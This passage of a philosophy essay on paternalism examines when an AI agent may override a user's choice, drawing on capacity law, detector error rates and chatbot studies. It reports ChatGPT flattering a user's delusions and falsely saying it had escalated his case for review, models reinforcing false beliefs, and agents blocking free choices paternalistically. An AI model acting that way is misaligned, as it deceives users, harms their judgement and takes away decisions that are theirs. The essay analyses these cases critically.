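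Feinberg could add that the graver the risk, the more a person must know for her choice to count as voluntary. But declining information is also a self-regarding choice, and a person can make it after long, sober thought. If an agent accepts Mara's refusal to hear about a restaurant but overrides an equally considered refusal to hear about a danger to her life, it treats the two differently because of what she might lose. Overriding the second refusal is therefore hard paternalism, though it may well be right.

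### Whether impairment matters in itself

Hanna also questioned whether impairment matters as much as soft paternalists think. As Cohen reports, he argued that decisions to smoke nearly always involve some impaired deliberation or inattention to the smoker's own values. Soft paternalists therefore have trouble explaining why they should leave smokers alone. Impairment isn't enough to justify interference either, since Feinberg would let a drunk man have his ham sandwich. Impairment may then seem to be only a sign that someone is probably choosing badly. If so, we could ignore it whenever we already knew the choice was bad.

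This last step is a mistake. A surgeon needs both a patient's consent and a medical reason to operate. Consent doesn't justify a pointless operation, but it is still a separate requirement and not merely a sign that the operation will help. Similarly, justifying an intervention may require both an impairment and a danger.

Suppose manic Mara and reckless Mara would each lose 40,000 pounds and suffer equally for it. If impairment were only a sign of a bad choice, stopping one would be as easy to justify as stopping the other. I think most people would find it much harder to justify stopping reckless Mara.

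Cohen's reason, which draws on the philosopher William Glod, is that some people would rather be free to fail than have others keep them from failing, and this preference is part of how they want to live. Hanna could treat it as one more interest to weigh against the money. Cohen replies that such a person rejects the weighing, because she believes others have no reason to interfere with her for the sake of benefits she hasn't agreed to. This person's position may be too strict, but it is coherent, and it explains why impairment matters apart from the quality of the choice.

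### Ruinous choices made voluntarily

Arneson's best-known counterexample is Tom, whom he labels the Pouting Young Adult. Tom has lost a job he wanted, or a partner, or someone else has adopted the rabbit he wanted. He wants to express his disappointment by killing himself. He is not mentally ill, and he knows that he would get over it if he lived. Feinberg's view implies that Tom has a right to kill himself, and Arneson thinks any theory with that implication is badly flawed.

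In practice, anyone who met Tom should stop him while checking for depression, agitation and the other conditions on Feinberg's list. In Arneson's example, all such checks are complete and have found nothing. Insisting that Tom must be ill anyway would be the circular diagnosis that Feinberg warned against, and Arneson credits Feinberg for not using it to escape the problem.

Tom's case assumes that we can recognize his choice as both voluntary and terrible, so it does not show that voluntariness conceals a judgement about the good. Arneson instead attacks the importance of voluntariness, which he says soft paternalists turn into a "fetish". A lucky person may choose carelessly and still live very well, while an unlucky one may deliberate carefully and end in disaster. Arneson also argues that a ban on hard paternalism is unfair. People differ in how well they choose, mostly through no merit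 or fault of their own, and the ban benefits good choosers at the expense of bad ones, who tend to be worse off already.

Russ Shafer-Landau wrote in *Liberalism and Paternalism* (2005) that Feinberg's case had once convinced him but that he had become less sure. William Edmundson defended Feinberg in his comments on Arneson's essay (2005). He argued that Arneson had played down some of the drawbacks of hard paternalism, and that even if those drawbacks are sometimes worth accepting, their seriousness is a powerful argument against it. A reader who would stop Tom therefore has a reason to reject Feinberg's absolute ban on hard paternalism, but can still use his distinction between hard and soft paternalism to classify the interference.

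### When ordinary thinking is full of mistakes

Behavioral economists have found that people regularly misjudge risks and give too much weight to the present. Sarah Conly (2013), in *Against Autonomy*, concluded that governments should ban cigarettes and limit how much debt people can take on. She starts with a man about to drink antifreeze because he thinks it is a sports drink. We would grab his arm even if he refused to believe our warning. Conly thinks that many ordinary choices are similar, because they do serious harm and result from errors in thinking. Education often fails to correct these errors. For example, people still take up smoking after hearing that it is dangerous.

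Feinberg did not think every such error made a choice nonvoluntary. If it did, hardly any choice would be safe from interference. Someone who lights another cigarette while knowing it is unreasonable has a weak will, but may be neither ignorant nor under compulsion. Feinberg thought forcing such a person to behave more sensibly would infringe their autonomy. He took the same view of people who misjudge what matters most to them because they have trouble making up their minds. Sunstein says opponents of paternalism also doubt the research itself, because people who eat brownies and fudge may simply like them, and outsiders may be wrong to see a bias.

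Conly's argument about information is harder to answer. A motorcyclist may be able to recite the accident figures without having pictured life with a brain injury. Conly says there is no neutral way to decide whether he is informed, and that we spend most of our lives only "sort of" knowing such things. This is a problem for Feinberg, who wanted people who start taking heroin to feel the danger as well as know about it. An intervener could always say that anyone who really appreciated the danger would stop. Nobody could then count as both appreciating a danger and accepting it, and the standard would contain a judgement about the person's good.

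Feinberg's safety course avoids this by testing what riders know before they choose. He expected a few to pass and still ride without helmets, some because they loved danger and others because they couldn't be bothered, and he would have let them. An examination can't fully measure whether someone appreciates a danger, so borderline cases remain.

Conly infers from such cases that no natural line separates permissible from impermissible paternalism, and that we should simply compare costs and benefits. This inference is too quick, because states can differ clearly without a sharp line between them. No exact drink makes a person drunk, but someone who has had ten is in a different state from someone who has had one. Her evidence shows that many choices fall between clearly voluntary and clearly involuntary, and an honest intervener will often be unsure how to classify them.

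### An attempt to block the inference in law

The same problem arises in English law when patients refuse treatment or confused relatives give their money away. The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers England and Wales, treats people as unable to make a decision if they cannot understand the relevant information, retain it, "use or weigh" it in deciding, or communicate their decision. The inability must also result from an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain, a requirement that resembles Feinberg's demand for independent evidence.

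The Act also has principles that should stop assessors from mistaking disagreement for incapacity. Cheshire East Council's short public guide, *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, lists them. Assessors must assume that a person has capacity until someone establishes otherwise, and must take all practicable steps to help the person decide before concluding that they can't. They may not treat anyone as unable to decide "merely because" the decision is unwise. The word "merely" means that an unwise decision can still prompt an assessment and count alongside other evidence.

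The "use or weigh" test can then let the assessor's own values back into the judgement. If a man with severe depression refuses an operation to save his foot, he may understand that he will lose it, remember this the next day, and say clearly that he doesn't mind. Depression may still be preventing him from weighing the loss, or he may have weighed it and care less about his foot than most people do. What he has said fits both explanations, and an assessor who would do almost anything to keep a foot will probably find the first more convincing.

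A careful assessor can check whether a patient's answer depends on the facts by asking whether he would agree to the operation if it were painless, or if he could go home the next day. Mara's agent could ask whether she would still pay if the restaurant had closed for good yesterday. If she said yes, the agent would have reason to suspect that facts about the restaurant played no part in her decision. Asking these questions doesn't require a view about whether the original choice was wise.

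This method fails for people with absolute commitments. A Jehovah's Witness may refuse a blood transfusion however likely she is to die, without any impairment in her ability to weigh information. The assessor has to distinguish a conviction from a fixed idea caused by illness. The person's history helps, since a belief she has held for thirty years is unlikely to be a symptom of an illness that began last week. When a conviction is recent and unfamiliar, the assessor may end up relying on whether it seems worth holding.

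An intervener who cannot show that a choice is nonvoluntary but still wants to stop it should say openly that this is hard paternalism. Pope defends hard paternalism only under seven conditions, including strong evidence, significant harm, a high chance of success and no less restrictive alternative. The person's interest in making the particular choice freely must also be weak or irrational. Reckless Mara cares a great deal about helping her friend, and her reasons are easy to understand, so an agent that blocked her payment would probably fail Pope's test as well as Feinberg's.

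## When an AI judges whether a choice is voluntary

Feinberg expected voluntariness to be judged by someone close to the events, such as a police officer at the scene, a doctor, or a tribunal that investigates the facts. Mara's agent has her messages and bank records and knows the time. It has to use this information to judge whether she is manic, misinformed or reckless, while she waits for an answer.

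### What an agent can observe

Software can check for ignorance better than it can check for Feinberg's other four conditions. The agent can find out about the unpaid rent, see that no message to Mara has mentioned it, and tell her. Her reply will show whether the news changes her mind, though it won't prove that she has fully taken it in.

Competence is harder to judge by text, though not impossible. *Decision-making capacity, distress and decisional conflicts of patients with advanced cancer*, a study at two German university hospitals, used a standard interview called the MacCAT-T. It tests whether patients understand the facts about a treatment, apply them to their own situation, weigh the alternatives and express a consistent decision. The researchers interviewed patients by telephone, so an interviewer apparently doesn't need to see the patient. A language model could ask similar questions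 in a chat, but it couldn't verify that Mara was typing the answers.

Coercion and manipulation may leave no trace. If the restaurant's owner is standing behind Mara and dictating, her order looks the same as if she were alone. An agent that reads her email might notice that her friend has written eleven times this week, but it won't hear a phone call.

Temporary distortions such as mania leave more traces. Mara is awake at 3 a.m., she may be typing faster than usual, and she may have made three other large purchases since Monday. Her history helps most here because it lets the agent compare her behavior with her own past behavior rather than with an average customer's. But each of these signs has innocent explanations, and she could be working night shifts or furnishing a flat. People also conceal things, or put them in words that only they understand. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff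 and colleagues, 2026) describes a user of a mental health chatbot who had explained a private code of shapes and colors for self-harm and suicidal thoughts. When the user later wrote only in the code, the safety classifier did not react.

### What companies already detect

Companies already run detectors of this kind on hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. The company warns that these estimates may change significantly as its methods improve.

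These detectors mostly affect what ChatGPT writes back. It may try to calm the user, give a crisis line number, or pass the conversation to a model that OpenAI considers safer. Detection can also trigger an alert to someone the user named in advance. OpenAI has acknowledged that some content got past its safeguards, usually because the classifier rated it less serious than it was.

Age prediction restricts people more directly. OpenAI estimates whether a user is under 18 from their stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day they are active, their usage patterns and, according to its help pages, the general topics they discuss. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) explains that if the system can't tell, it applies the restrictions for teenagers and lets adults prove their age. This default reverses the Mental Capacity Act's presumption of capacity.

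TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that the system has wrongly put adult subscribers in the teenage version, and suggests that late-night use may be one of the triggers. A related system, which is supposed to warn parents when a child is in danger, has missed cases. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, describes tests by the children's media group Common Sense Media. A tester posing as a 13-year-old talked about self-harm for 15 minutes on an account linked to a parent, and the parent got no alert. Longer conversations, some lasting an hour, also produced no alerts.

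If ChatGPT mistakes an adult for a teenager, the adult can correct the error by documenting their date of birth, but Mara has no document to prove that she isn't manic.

### How well language models assess people

*Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment* (Aydogan, Sevindik and colleagues, 2026) came close to testing the legal version of this judgement. Forensic specialists wrote anonymous summaries of the files of 234 adults whom Turkish civil courts had sent for assessment, and removed any wording that gave away the result. ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet then read the summaries, along with the relevant law, and chose either one of four legal grounds for protection or no guardianship. The researchers compared the answers with the recommendations of a board of three medical specialists.

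The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, agreed with the board in 86.3% of cases, but a program that always recommended full guardianship would have agreed in 65.8%. The models did worst on 27 people for whom the board recommended a milder measure, which Turkish law provides for old age, disability or serious illness and which depends on the person's own request. They matched the board in only about 30% of these cases. The summaries did not say whether the person had made a request, which the models needed to know, but they usually recommended full guardianship, the more restrictive option. A month later, all three models gave the same answers at least 94% of the time. Newer models may well do better, but they would still depend on specialists to examine the person and decide which findings belong in the summary, and Mara's agent has no such help.

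Assessors can also describe a person accurately and then reach a conclusion that doesn't follow from the description. In *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency*, Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues (2026) had 35 physicians and psychologists and seven language models decide who should receive support for neurodevelopmental disorders. Ratings of how well patients functioned did not significantly predict the decision in either group, though with samples this small the study could have missed a real connection. The models also rated their own intellectual humility higher than the clinicians did, but models that rated themselves humbler were no more consistent, so an agent doesn't become more careful by adding "I may be wrong about this" to its verdict on Mara.

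Researchers have tested crisis conversations more thoroughly. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) ran 125 configurations of 33 models through 200 simulated conversations about suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse, including some with no risk. An automated judge, calibrated against clinicians, scored the results. The models averaged 99.8 out of 100 on clinical judgement. They averaged 79.9 on exploring the risk, meaning whether they asked the questions a clinician would need to ask, and the weakest configuration scored 22.1.

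This weakness matters greatly for soft paternalism because a model that recognises danger but asks few questions has Feinberg's justification for interrupting a choice but doesn't carry out the inquiry that should follow. A model can also recognise a crisis and respond inadequately. *DistressBench* (2026) tested 25 leading models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm for which clinicians had specified what a good reply should contain. When a model fully recognised the crisis, it still left out at least one specified step for connecting the person with help 35.3% of the time.

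The experts who set these standards don't always agree. In K-Bench, pairs of clinicians gave the same rating for the severity of suicide risk only 65.7% of the time. OpenAI's clinicians agreed 71 to 77% of the time on whether a model's response was desirable. A program that closely matches the experts' consensus can still be wrong about a particular person, because the consensus may be wrong.

### Why most alarms can be false

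Even a very accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if the condition it looks for is rare. Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion weekly users, and 0.15% of them, or 1.8 million, are in the state the detector is meant to find. The detector flags 90% of these users (its sensitivity) and correctly does not flag 99% of everyone else (its specificity), or 99.9% in a better version.

| | 99% specificity | 99.9% specificity |
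|---|---|---|
| Affected users flagged | 1,620,000 | 1,620,000 |
| Affected users missed | 180,000 | 180,000 |
| Unaffected users flagged | 11,982,000 | 1,198,200 |
| Share of flags that are correct | about 12% | about 57% |

At 99% specificity, nearly nine out of ten flagged users are not in the state. OpenAI describes the same problem in a footnote to its figures and compares it to testing for a rare disease. Raising specificity by less than one percentage point removes more than ten million false flags. Making the detector more sensitive would help some of the 180,000 people it misses but would hardly change the proportion of flags that are correct.

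The errors also accumulate. If a system with 99% specificity screened users every week and its errors fell at random, about 41% of unaffected users would be falsely flagged at least once within a year. In practice, it would probably flag the same people repeatedly, for example because they work nights or write dark fiction. The errors would then harm fewer people but do much more harm to each of them.

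Stamatis and colleagues found a similar pattern in real use of Ash, a mental health support chatbot. Several of them work for the company that makes it. Clinicians who did not know what the detector had flagged read 600 randomly chosen conversations and found signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. The detector had flagged all six and five others, so only 54.5% of its flags were correct even though its specificity was 99.2%. Six cases are too few to establish its sensitivity, which could be as low as 54%. If the detector performed equally well in a population where 0.15% of conversations involved such risks, rather than the 1% in this sample, only about 15% of its flags would be correct.

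The company says the setting is deliberately cautious, since a clinician reviews the flagged conversations. That is a good defence when a flag leads only to a second look, but it would not justify freezing eleven people's bank accounts when only six of them were in danger.

### Why distress is not a finding of nonvoluntariness

Even if an AI correctly flags someone as distressed, that doesn't show that their choice is nonvoluntary. The German cancer study measured patients' distress and decision-making capacity separately, which makes sense because a distressed патient may still have capacity. Someone who has just learned that their cancer is incurable may have good reason to be terrified, and can still understand the treatment, weigh it and refuse it.

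Feinberg's conditions also apply to a particular choice. If Mara is grieving for her father, that might explain why she wants to put her savings into his favorite restaurant, but it probably has nothing to do with her decision to renew her car insurance. A detector that labels the whole conversation or account can't make this distinction. The agent would have to show that her distress is causing the particular decision, much as ignorance counts only if she is choosing because of it.

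Some detectors combine distress and incapacity by design. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) rated how vulnerable people seemed in conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Its scale counted users as moderately vulnerable if they showed acute distress, a major disruption in life, or compromised decision-making capacity. Combining them makes sense in research on who might be open to harmful influence. But a woman getting divorced and a woman who can't follow a sentence could receive the same rating, and only the second woman's rating would bear on whether her choices are voluntary.

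The opposite mistake is also possible. Mania often feels wonderful, so Mara may sound happier when manic than she has in years. A detector based on signs of distress could judge her choices voluntary while she is manic and flag them when she is not manic but is anxious about a risk she fully understands.

### A rule for acting under uncertainty

An agent can never be certain about Mara's state of mind, so it needs some way to decide how much doubt justifies stopping her. Decision theory suggests one. Let p be the probability that her choice is nonvoluntary. Let H be the harm that the agent prevents by stopping her if it is nonvoluntary, and C the cost of overriding her if she is choosing freely. Stopping her then has an expected benefit of p × H and an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. The benefit is greater when

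p × H > (1 − p) × C.

Adding p × C to both sides gives p × (C + H) > C, so the agent should intervene if

p > C / (C + H).

If the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, the agent stops Mara only if it thinks her choice is more likely than not to be nonvoluntary. If C is 1 and H is 99, the threshold falls to 1%. The agent then stops someone who is 98% likely to be choosing freely, because her p of 2% is above the threshold. Among a hundred such people, it overrides 98 free choices to prevent two nonvoluntary ones.

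The rule also shows how a detector's errors affect the decision. Suppose, generously, that every correct flag in the first column of the table meant that the user's next choice was nonvoluntary. After a flag, p would then be about 12%, and under the rule, the AI would intervene whenever the harm was more than about seven times as bad as overriding a free choice.

This is arguably soft paternalism, because the harm counts only if the choice is nonvoluntary. If the agent knew that Mara was choosing freely, p would be zero and the rule would never let it stop her, however large H was. A hard paternalist would count the harm to her whether or not she chose freely. Feinberg used almost the same proportions in his hundred-to-one reasoning about slavery contracts.

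But the rule weighs sovereignty against harm, which Feinberg's argument from sovereignty was supposed to rule out. If C were infinite, the threshold would be 100%, and nobody could stop a man from eating arsenic as long as there was the slightest chance that he meant to. So anyone who allows intervention under uncertainty accepts a finite C, at least implicitly. H has no upper limit, however, and as the possible harm grows, the threshold approaches zero. Eventually nothing Mara could say would bring p below it. At that point the rule forbids her choice because of the danger alone, which is hard paternalism in practice, even though the formula still contains p.

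Questions and short delays make this outcome easier to avoid. They burden a free chooser much less than a refusal does, so the rule justifies them at a much lower p. More importantly, the answers change p. Suppose the agent begins at 2% and asks Mara about the rent, her sleep and what she will live on next month. Suppose 95% of people who are choosing freely would answer such questions well, as would 30% of those who aren't. If Mara answers well, p falls to about 0.6%, below the 1% threshold, so the agent has to make the payment. If she answers badly, p rises to about 22%, and the agent has a reason to keep holding the money while it finds out more. About five of the 98 free choosers in every hundred people would face further delay, whereas an immediate block would have stopped all 98.

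If H were 999, though, the threshold would be 0.1%, and Mara would still be above it after giving good answers. The agent would be asking questions whose answers couldn't release her. Before asking, a soft paternalist should therefore decide which answers will release the person, and then release her if she gives them. Respecting free choices requires accepting that this protects a few people less well than the formula would.

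Mild interventions can also do more harm than they seem to. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026), a primer, cites 2025 work by Santos and colleagues, who tested six well-known models and found that few consistently offered practical support or kept the conversation open. Judd and colleagues found that one open-source model became less likely to invite further conversation as a user gave more signs of suicidal thinking. Even a standard message with a telephone number may do harm if it ends the only conversation that someone in danger was having.

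### When the AI has helped to impair the choice

The calculation so far treats the agent as only an observer of Mara's state of mind, but the agent may have helped produce it. If she has talked to it about the restaurant every night for a month and it has praised her business instincts each time, she is confident at 3 a.m. partly because of that praise.

Sharma and colleagues looked for this sort of influence in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each of three risks in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe: that the AI might distort the user's beliefs about reality, make value judgements for the user, or take over decisions and actions that depend on the user's values. When the researchers compared the model's ratings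 with human ones, over 95% were within one level. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, since a model that rated a mild case as moderate would pass.

Severe cases were rare, occurring in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions, according to Anthropic's summary. Mild cases of each kind occurred in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70. These figures measure the potential for harm. The researchers found signs that users had adopted false beliefs and acted on them in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of actions that didn't reflect users' own values in 0.018%. Because severe cases are so rare, even a low rate of false alarms could account for many of those counted, and the researchers warn against treating the rates as precise.

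Most often the AI agreed with something false that the user already suspected, for example that relatives or the government were persecuting them. It rarely invented the belief. If the user then breaks off contact with a relative, the choice does not meet Feinberg's fourth condition, because it results from a false belief that the AI has strengthened. Cases in which users handed over decisions are less clear. Adults may voluntarily ask others what to do, and according to the study, deference is not a problem in itself. Mara's choice could be fully voluntary even if the agent suggested the restaurant.

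In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share fell below average when users seemed to have acted on the AI's judgements or scripts, often with regret. But users who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated their conversations highly. People who choose to give ratings aren't typical, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more cautious reply. Even so, a company that trains its model to earn approval could be rewarding it for making people's choices less voluntary.

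Over about a month in 2025, ChatGPT encouraged Allan Brooks's belief that the fate of the world depended on him. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) analysed more than a million words of the transcripts with Brooks's permission, using classifiers that OpenAI had helped develop. According to Futurism, over 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks showed "unwavering agreement". When Brooks realised what had happened and asked ChatGPT to report it, ChatGPT replied that it had escalated the conversation for human review, which it had no ability to do.

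A model that agrees this readily is a poor judge of whether the resulting choice is free. In a long conversation, the user's belief will fit everything the model has already written, so it may look well supported. A separate system that examines both sides of the conversation has a better chance of noticing the problem, as the classifiers did with Brooks. If the agent has told Mara for weeks that the restaurant is a safe investment, it should begin by saying that it was wrong and why. Blocking the payment without this correction would take away her decision and leave her with the false belief.

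### The cost of not acting

Despite these errors and conflicts of interest, the death of Sophie Rottenberg is a strong reason to doubt that an AI should simply answer what people ask and ignore their state of mind. MPR News' *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), a report by NPR, describes how Rottenberg, a 29-year-old health policy analyst, used ChatGPT as a therapist for months before she died by suicide in February 2025. She had told it about her suicidal thoughts, but her parents, her best friend and her human therapist did not know.

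Rottenberg had described her suicidal thoughts in plain words, so no subtle detection was necessary. ChatGPT replied with sympathy and a list that included seeking professional help, making a safety plan and calling a crisis line. Her mother, Laura Reiley, says it never assessed the danger, as a therapist would have. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside read the conversations and concluded that the chatbot answered Rottenberg's requests but "wasn't necessarily responding to the state of mind that she was in". Whiteside would have talked about the suicidal thoughts first and explored why Rottenberg didn't want to tell her therapist or anyone else.

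Nobody can know whether such questions would have saved her. Reiley believes that without the chatbot her daughter would have confided more in the people around her and might still be alive. If so, a chatbot that listens and does little else can be worse than no chatbot. On Feinberg's view, the finality of death was enough to justify stopping to ask, even if nobody had found that Rottenberg's choices were nonvoluntary. The models' weak K-Bench scores for exploring risk suggest that this failure was not limited to one conversation.

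It is less clear that the chatbot should have told someone. An alert to her parents might have brought help, but it would also have revealed what she had chosen to keep from them. The psychologist Vaile Wright told NPR that people turn to chatbots partly because they feel they are a burden to others and the software doesn't judge them. Some would probably stop confiding in a chatbot that reported them, and then the software couldn't detect the risk and their families wouldn't know about it. Holly Wilcox, who directs a center for suicide prevention at Johns Hopkins, would like a trained person to be able to join the conversation and ask what is going on. That would require a great many trained people, because with the less accurate detector in the table, they would join about seven conversations with people who were not at risk for every one with someone who was.

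## Hypothetical and idealized consent

An unconscious woman arrives at an emergency room and will die without a blood transfusion. Doctors normally need a patient's permission, and she can't give it. Most people think the doctors may treat her anyway, and a natural explanation is that she would have agreed if she had been awake. Philosophers call this hypothetical consent, meaning consent that a person has not given but would give if asked under stated conditions.

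Someone could defend blocking Mara's payment in the same way. She hasn't agreed to the block, but perhaps she would if she knew about the rent, or if she weren't manic, or if she were more sensible about money. A soft paternalist only has to show that Mara's order doesn't express her will, but this defence also has to show what her will is, even though Mara, unlike the patient, is awake and asking for the opposite.

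### Ronald Dworkin's objection

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls imagined people agreeing on the basic principles of their society while temporarily ignorant of their own talents, tastes and ambitions. He argued that the principles they would choose in this "original position" are just. Ronald Dworkin (not Gerald Dworkin, whose definition of paternalism appeared earlier) objected in *The Original Position* (1973) that nobody had ever made this agreement. He wrote that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all", rather than a weaker version of a real one.

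Ronald Dworkin illustrated this with a poker game in which the players find, in the middle of a hand, that the deck is a card short. One player wants to abandon the hand, but another refuses because he is about to win. He would certainly have agreed to abandon such hands if someone had raised the matter before the game. But he never did agree, so he isn't breaking his word by refusing. The other players can still argue that abandoning the hand is fair, and Dworkin thought this was their real argument.

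In a second example, you don't know on Monday that your painting is valuable, and you would sell it for $100 if someone offered. On Tuesday you learn what it is worth. The fact that you would have accepted on Monday doesn't entitle anyone to force you to sell it for $100 on Wednesday. Similarly, Mara might have agreed to a block on large payments if her agent had suggested one last month, when she was worried about money. But if the agent never suggested one, she has no agreement to keep tonight.

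Ronald Dworkin made an exception for the unconscious patient. If a man would have agreed to a transfusion, that helps to justify giving him one, even if he later undergoes a religious conversion and condemns the doctor. His will already inclined towards the transfusion at the time and in the circumstances of the decision, so he lost nothing by not being asked. The exception doesn't extend to Mara, because her agent would be appealing to what she would say in other circumstances against what she is saying now.

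### Evidence and justification

Hypothetical consent can be evidence of what someone values, or it can itself help make an intervention permissible. Enoch mentions a case in which it may be only evidence. A train reaches the last stop, and you gently touch a sleeping passenger to wake him, because he would surely want you to. If he had told you beforehand that he wanted to be left asleep, you would not need to guess what he wanted.

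The difference matters for an AI agent because evidence of this kind is valuable mainly when nobody can ask the person. Doctors have to guess what an unconscious patient would say, perhaps with help from her family or an algorithm that predicts patients' choices. Mara's agent can instead tell her about the rent and see what she does.

To justify a block without asking her, hypothetical consent would have to do more than provide evidence. Enoch sets out an argument that it never can. Applied to the patient, it goes like this:

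1. The doctors may give the transfusion because she would consent to it.
2. She would consent because of certain reasons, such as wanting to live.
3. If one thing holds because of a second, and the second because of a third, then the first holds because of the third.
4. So the doctors may give the transfusion because of those reasons.
5. So her hypothetical consent does no work in justifying it.

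Enoch accepts the first four steps, at least for the sake of argument, but denies that the fifth follows. He compares consent to solubility. Different physical structures can make a substance soluble in water, but to explain its effect on a living thing, it may be enough to know that it dissolves. Similarly, the patient might consent because she fears death, obeys doctors, or wants to finish a philosophy paper, and the doctors don't need to know which. The fact that she would consent, whatever her reason, can be what makes the treatment permissible.

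The reply works less well if we ask what someone would accept if she were rational. On many views, being rational means responding to good reasons. Saying that a rational Mara would agree to the block then means only that there are good reasons for the block, so her hypothetical agreement adds no support to the agent's own opinion of the restaurant.

### What Enoch's patients show

Enoch still has to explain why hypothetical consent should matter. He asks why we want the actual thing, and then whether a hypothetical version would serve the same purpose. For example, we want water when we're thirsty because it quenches thirst, which hypothetical water can't do. He thinks actual consent matters both because it respects a person's sovereignty and because it helps her live by her own commitments.

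He tests the second reason on two more unconscious patients who need blood. One is a Christian Scientist with a deep religious commitment to refusing transfusions, and the other is a man terrified of needles. Both would refuse if they were awake. Enoch thinks the doctors may treat the anxious man, and that treating the Christian Scientist is at least more troubling, though he isn't sure it would be wrong.

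Several simple tests miss this difference. Both patients would refuse if conscious. We can suppose that both would accept if fully rational, because he would lose his fear and she would lose her faith. Enoch also thinks the difference would remain even if she were glad about the transfusion afterwards.

He explains that her refusal is closer to the center of who she is, and following the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, he describes this in terms of desires about desires. She wants to refuse blood and wants to remain someone who refuses it, whereas the anxious man wants to avoid the needle but would gladly lose that wish. Giving blood to her, unlike giving it to him, is therefore an assault on the self. The hypothetical consent that matters is the consent a person would give under conditions that bring out the desires she identifies with and filter out those she regards as alien.

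Enoch discusses an awkward case for this account. Suppose that a sincere Christian Scientist would weaken at the point of death and ask for blood. If he is unconscious, his deepest commitment favors letting him die, while the answer he would give if awake favors saving him. Enoch admits that he doesn't know which should count for more.

Hypothetical consent cannot serve the other purpose, respecting sovereignty. If a decision is yours and you have made it, what you would have decided under other conditions doesn't matter. Enoch's clearest example is sex. When a person has refused, the claim that she would have agreed if she had been calmer or better informed does not make sex with her permissible.

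If Mara regards her night-time enthusiasms as an affliction, she resembles the man with the fear of needles. Blocking her payment is then less objectionable than if she were proud of her impulsive generosity, but she still hasn't permitted it. Enoch reads Cynthia Stark's *Hypothetical Consent and Justification* (2000) as holding that hypothetical consent may give a person reasons of her own without changing what others may do to her. On that view, the agent could say to Mara, "You've told me you always regret these payments", and leave her to act on it.

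Enoch cites an example from Japa Pallikkathayil that adds another complication. A colleague would happily lend you a book if you asked, but would resent your taking it without asking. Mara might likewise agree at once to a delay until morning if her agent asked, but be furious if it imposed one unasked.

### When the person refuses

These cases suggest that a competent person's actual refusal overrides any hypothetical consent to the contrary. This rule should apply only to people who know the relevant facts or have knowingly declined to hear them. Mill's example of the unsafe bridge shows why. The man resists a bystander whose help he would accept if he knew the danger. He believes the bridge is safe, so he is not refusing protection from a danger he knows about.

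Slips are another exception, though a small one. Enoch describes a composer who has apparently written a wrong note. Someone who corrects the score may be respecting her authority over her music. If she is there and insists that the note is right, we might still change it out of loyalty to her deeper aims, but we can't claim to be respecting her authority. If Mara types 400,000 pounds when she has only 40,000, her agent can reasonably assume a slip and ask. Once she has confirmed the figure, the agent can no longer assume that it was a slip.

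The man who fears needles is a harder test if he is awake. He understands that he will die without blood, wishes he weren't afraid, and refuses. Enoch is unsure, but thinks it may be permissible to treat him. In a similar English case, *Re MB* (1997), a woman agreed to a caesarean but refused the anaesthetic needle. The Court of Appeal held that her phobia had temporarily deprived her of capacity. If this was right, her refusal wasn't competent, so soft paternalism covers the case and the rule still holds. If a frightened patient does have capacity, treating him anyway is hard paternalism, though the doctors may have a good reason for it, since his life is at stake and he is refusing out of a fear he wishes he didn't have.

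Accepting the rule would therefore allow some people to die because of fears they themselves despise, but without it an intervener could answer any refusal by claiming that a better version of the person would consent.

The rule protects requests as well as refusals. If the weak-willed Christian Scientist is awake and asks for blood, Enoch thinks the doctors clearly should give it to him, whatever his religion requires. An agent that thinks Mara is betraying her lifelong thrift tonight is in much the same position as a doctor who wants to hold that patient to his faith.

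### VanDeVeer's test and Rawls's account of paternalism

When a person cannot give a competent answer, someone must decide whose hypothetical consent counts. In *Paternalistic Intervention* (1986), Donald VanDeVeer distinguished what the particular person would agree to from what a fully rational person would agree to, and based his test on the former. Roughly, one may interfere with a generally competent person for her own good if she would validly consent to it were she aware of the relevant circumstances and not substantially impaired in her normal capacities for deliberation. The interference must also not wrong anyone else.

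"Normal" refers to Mara's own usual capacities. If she is ordinarily impulsive, generous and bad at arithmetic, she remains so in the test. Reckless Mara already knows about the restaurant and is thinking as she always does, so her hypothetical answer is the same as her actual one, and the agent must pay. For manic Mara, the agent has to consider what she, when well, would want done during a manic episode. Her past remarks about earlier episodes would be good evidence of this, but other customers' spending habits would be poor evidence.

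Rawls allowed paternalism only when a person's reason or will has evidently failed. He argued that people in the original position, who don't know whether they will suffer such a failure, would want protection against it. In his view, anyone who intervenes should follow the person's own settled preferences, as long as these are not irrational. If those preferences are unknown, the intervener should secure what Rawls called primary goods, such as liberty and income, which people need whatever else they want.

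Ronald Dworkin's objection applies to the first part of this account, because nobody in the original position actually authorised anything. But Rawls's instructions are sensible even without the imaginary agreement. Under them, an intervener relies on general assumptions only where it doesn't know enough about the individual. An agent that started work yesterday knows little about Mara except that people generally need their savings, but one with ten years of her messages has much less excuse for treating her as an average person.

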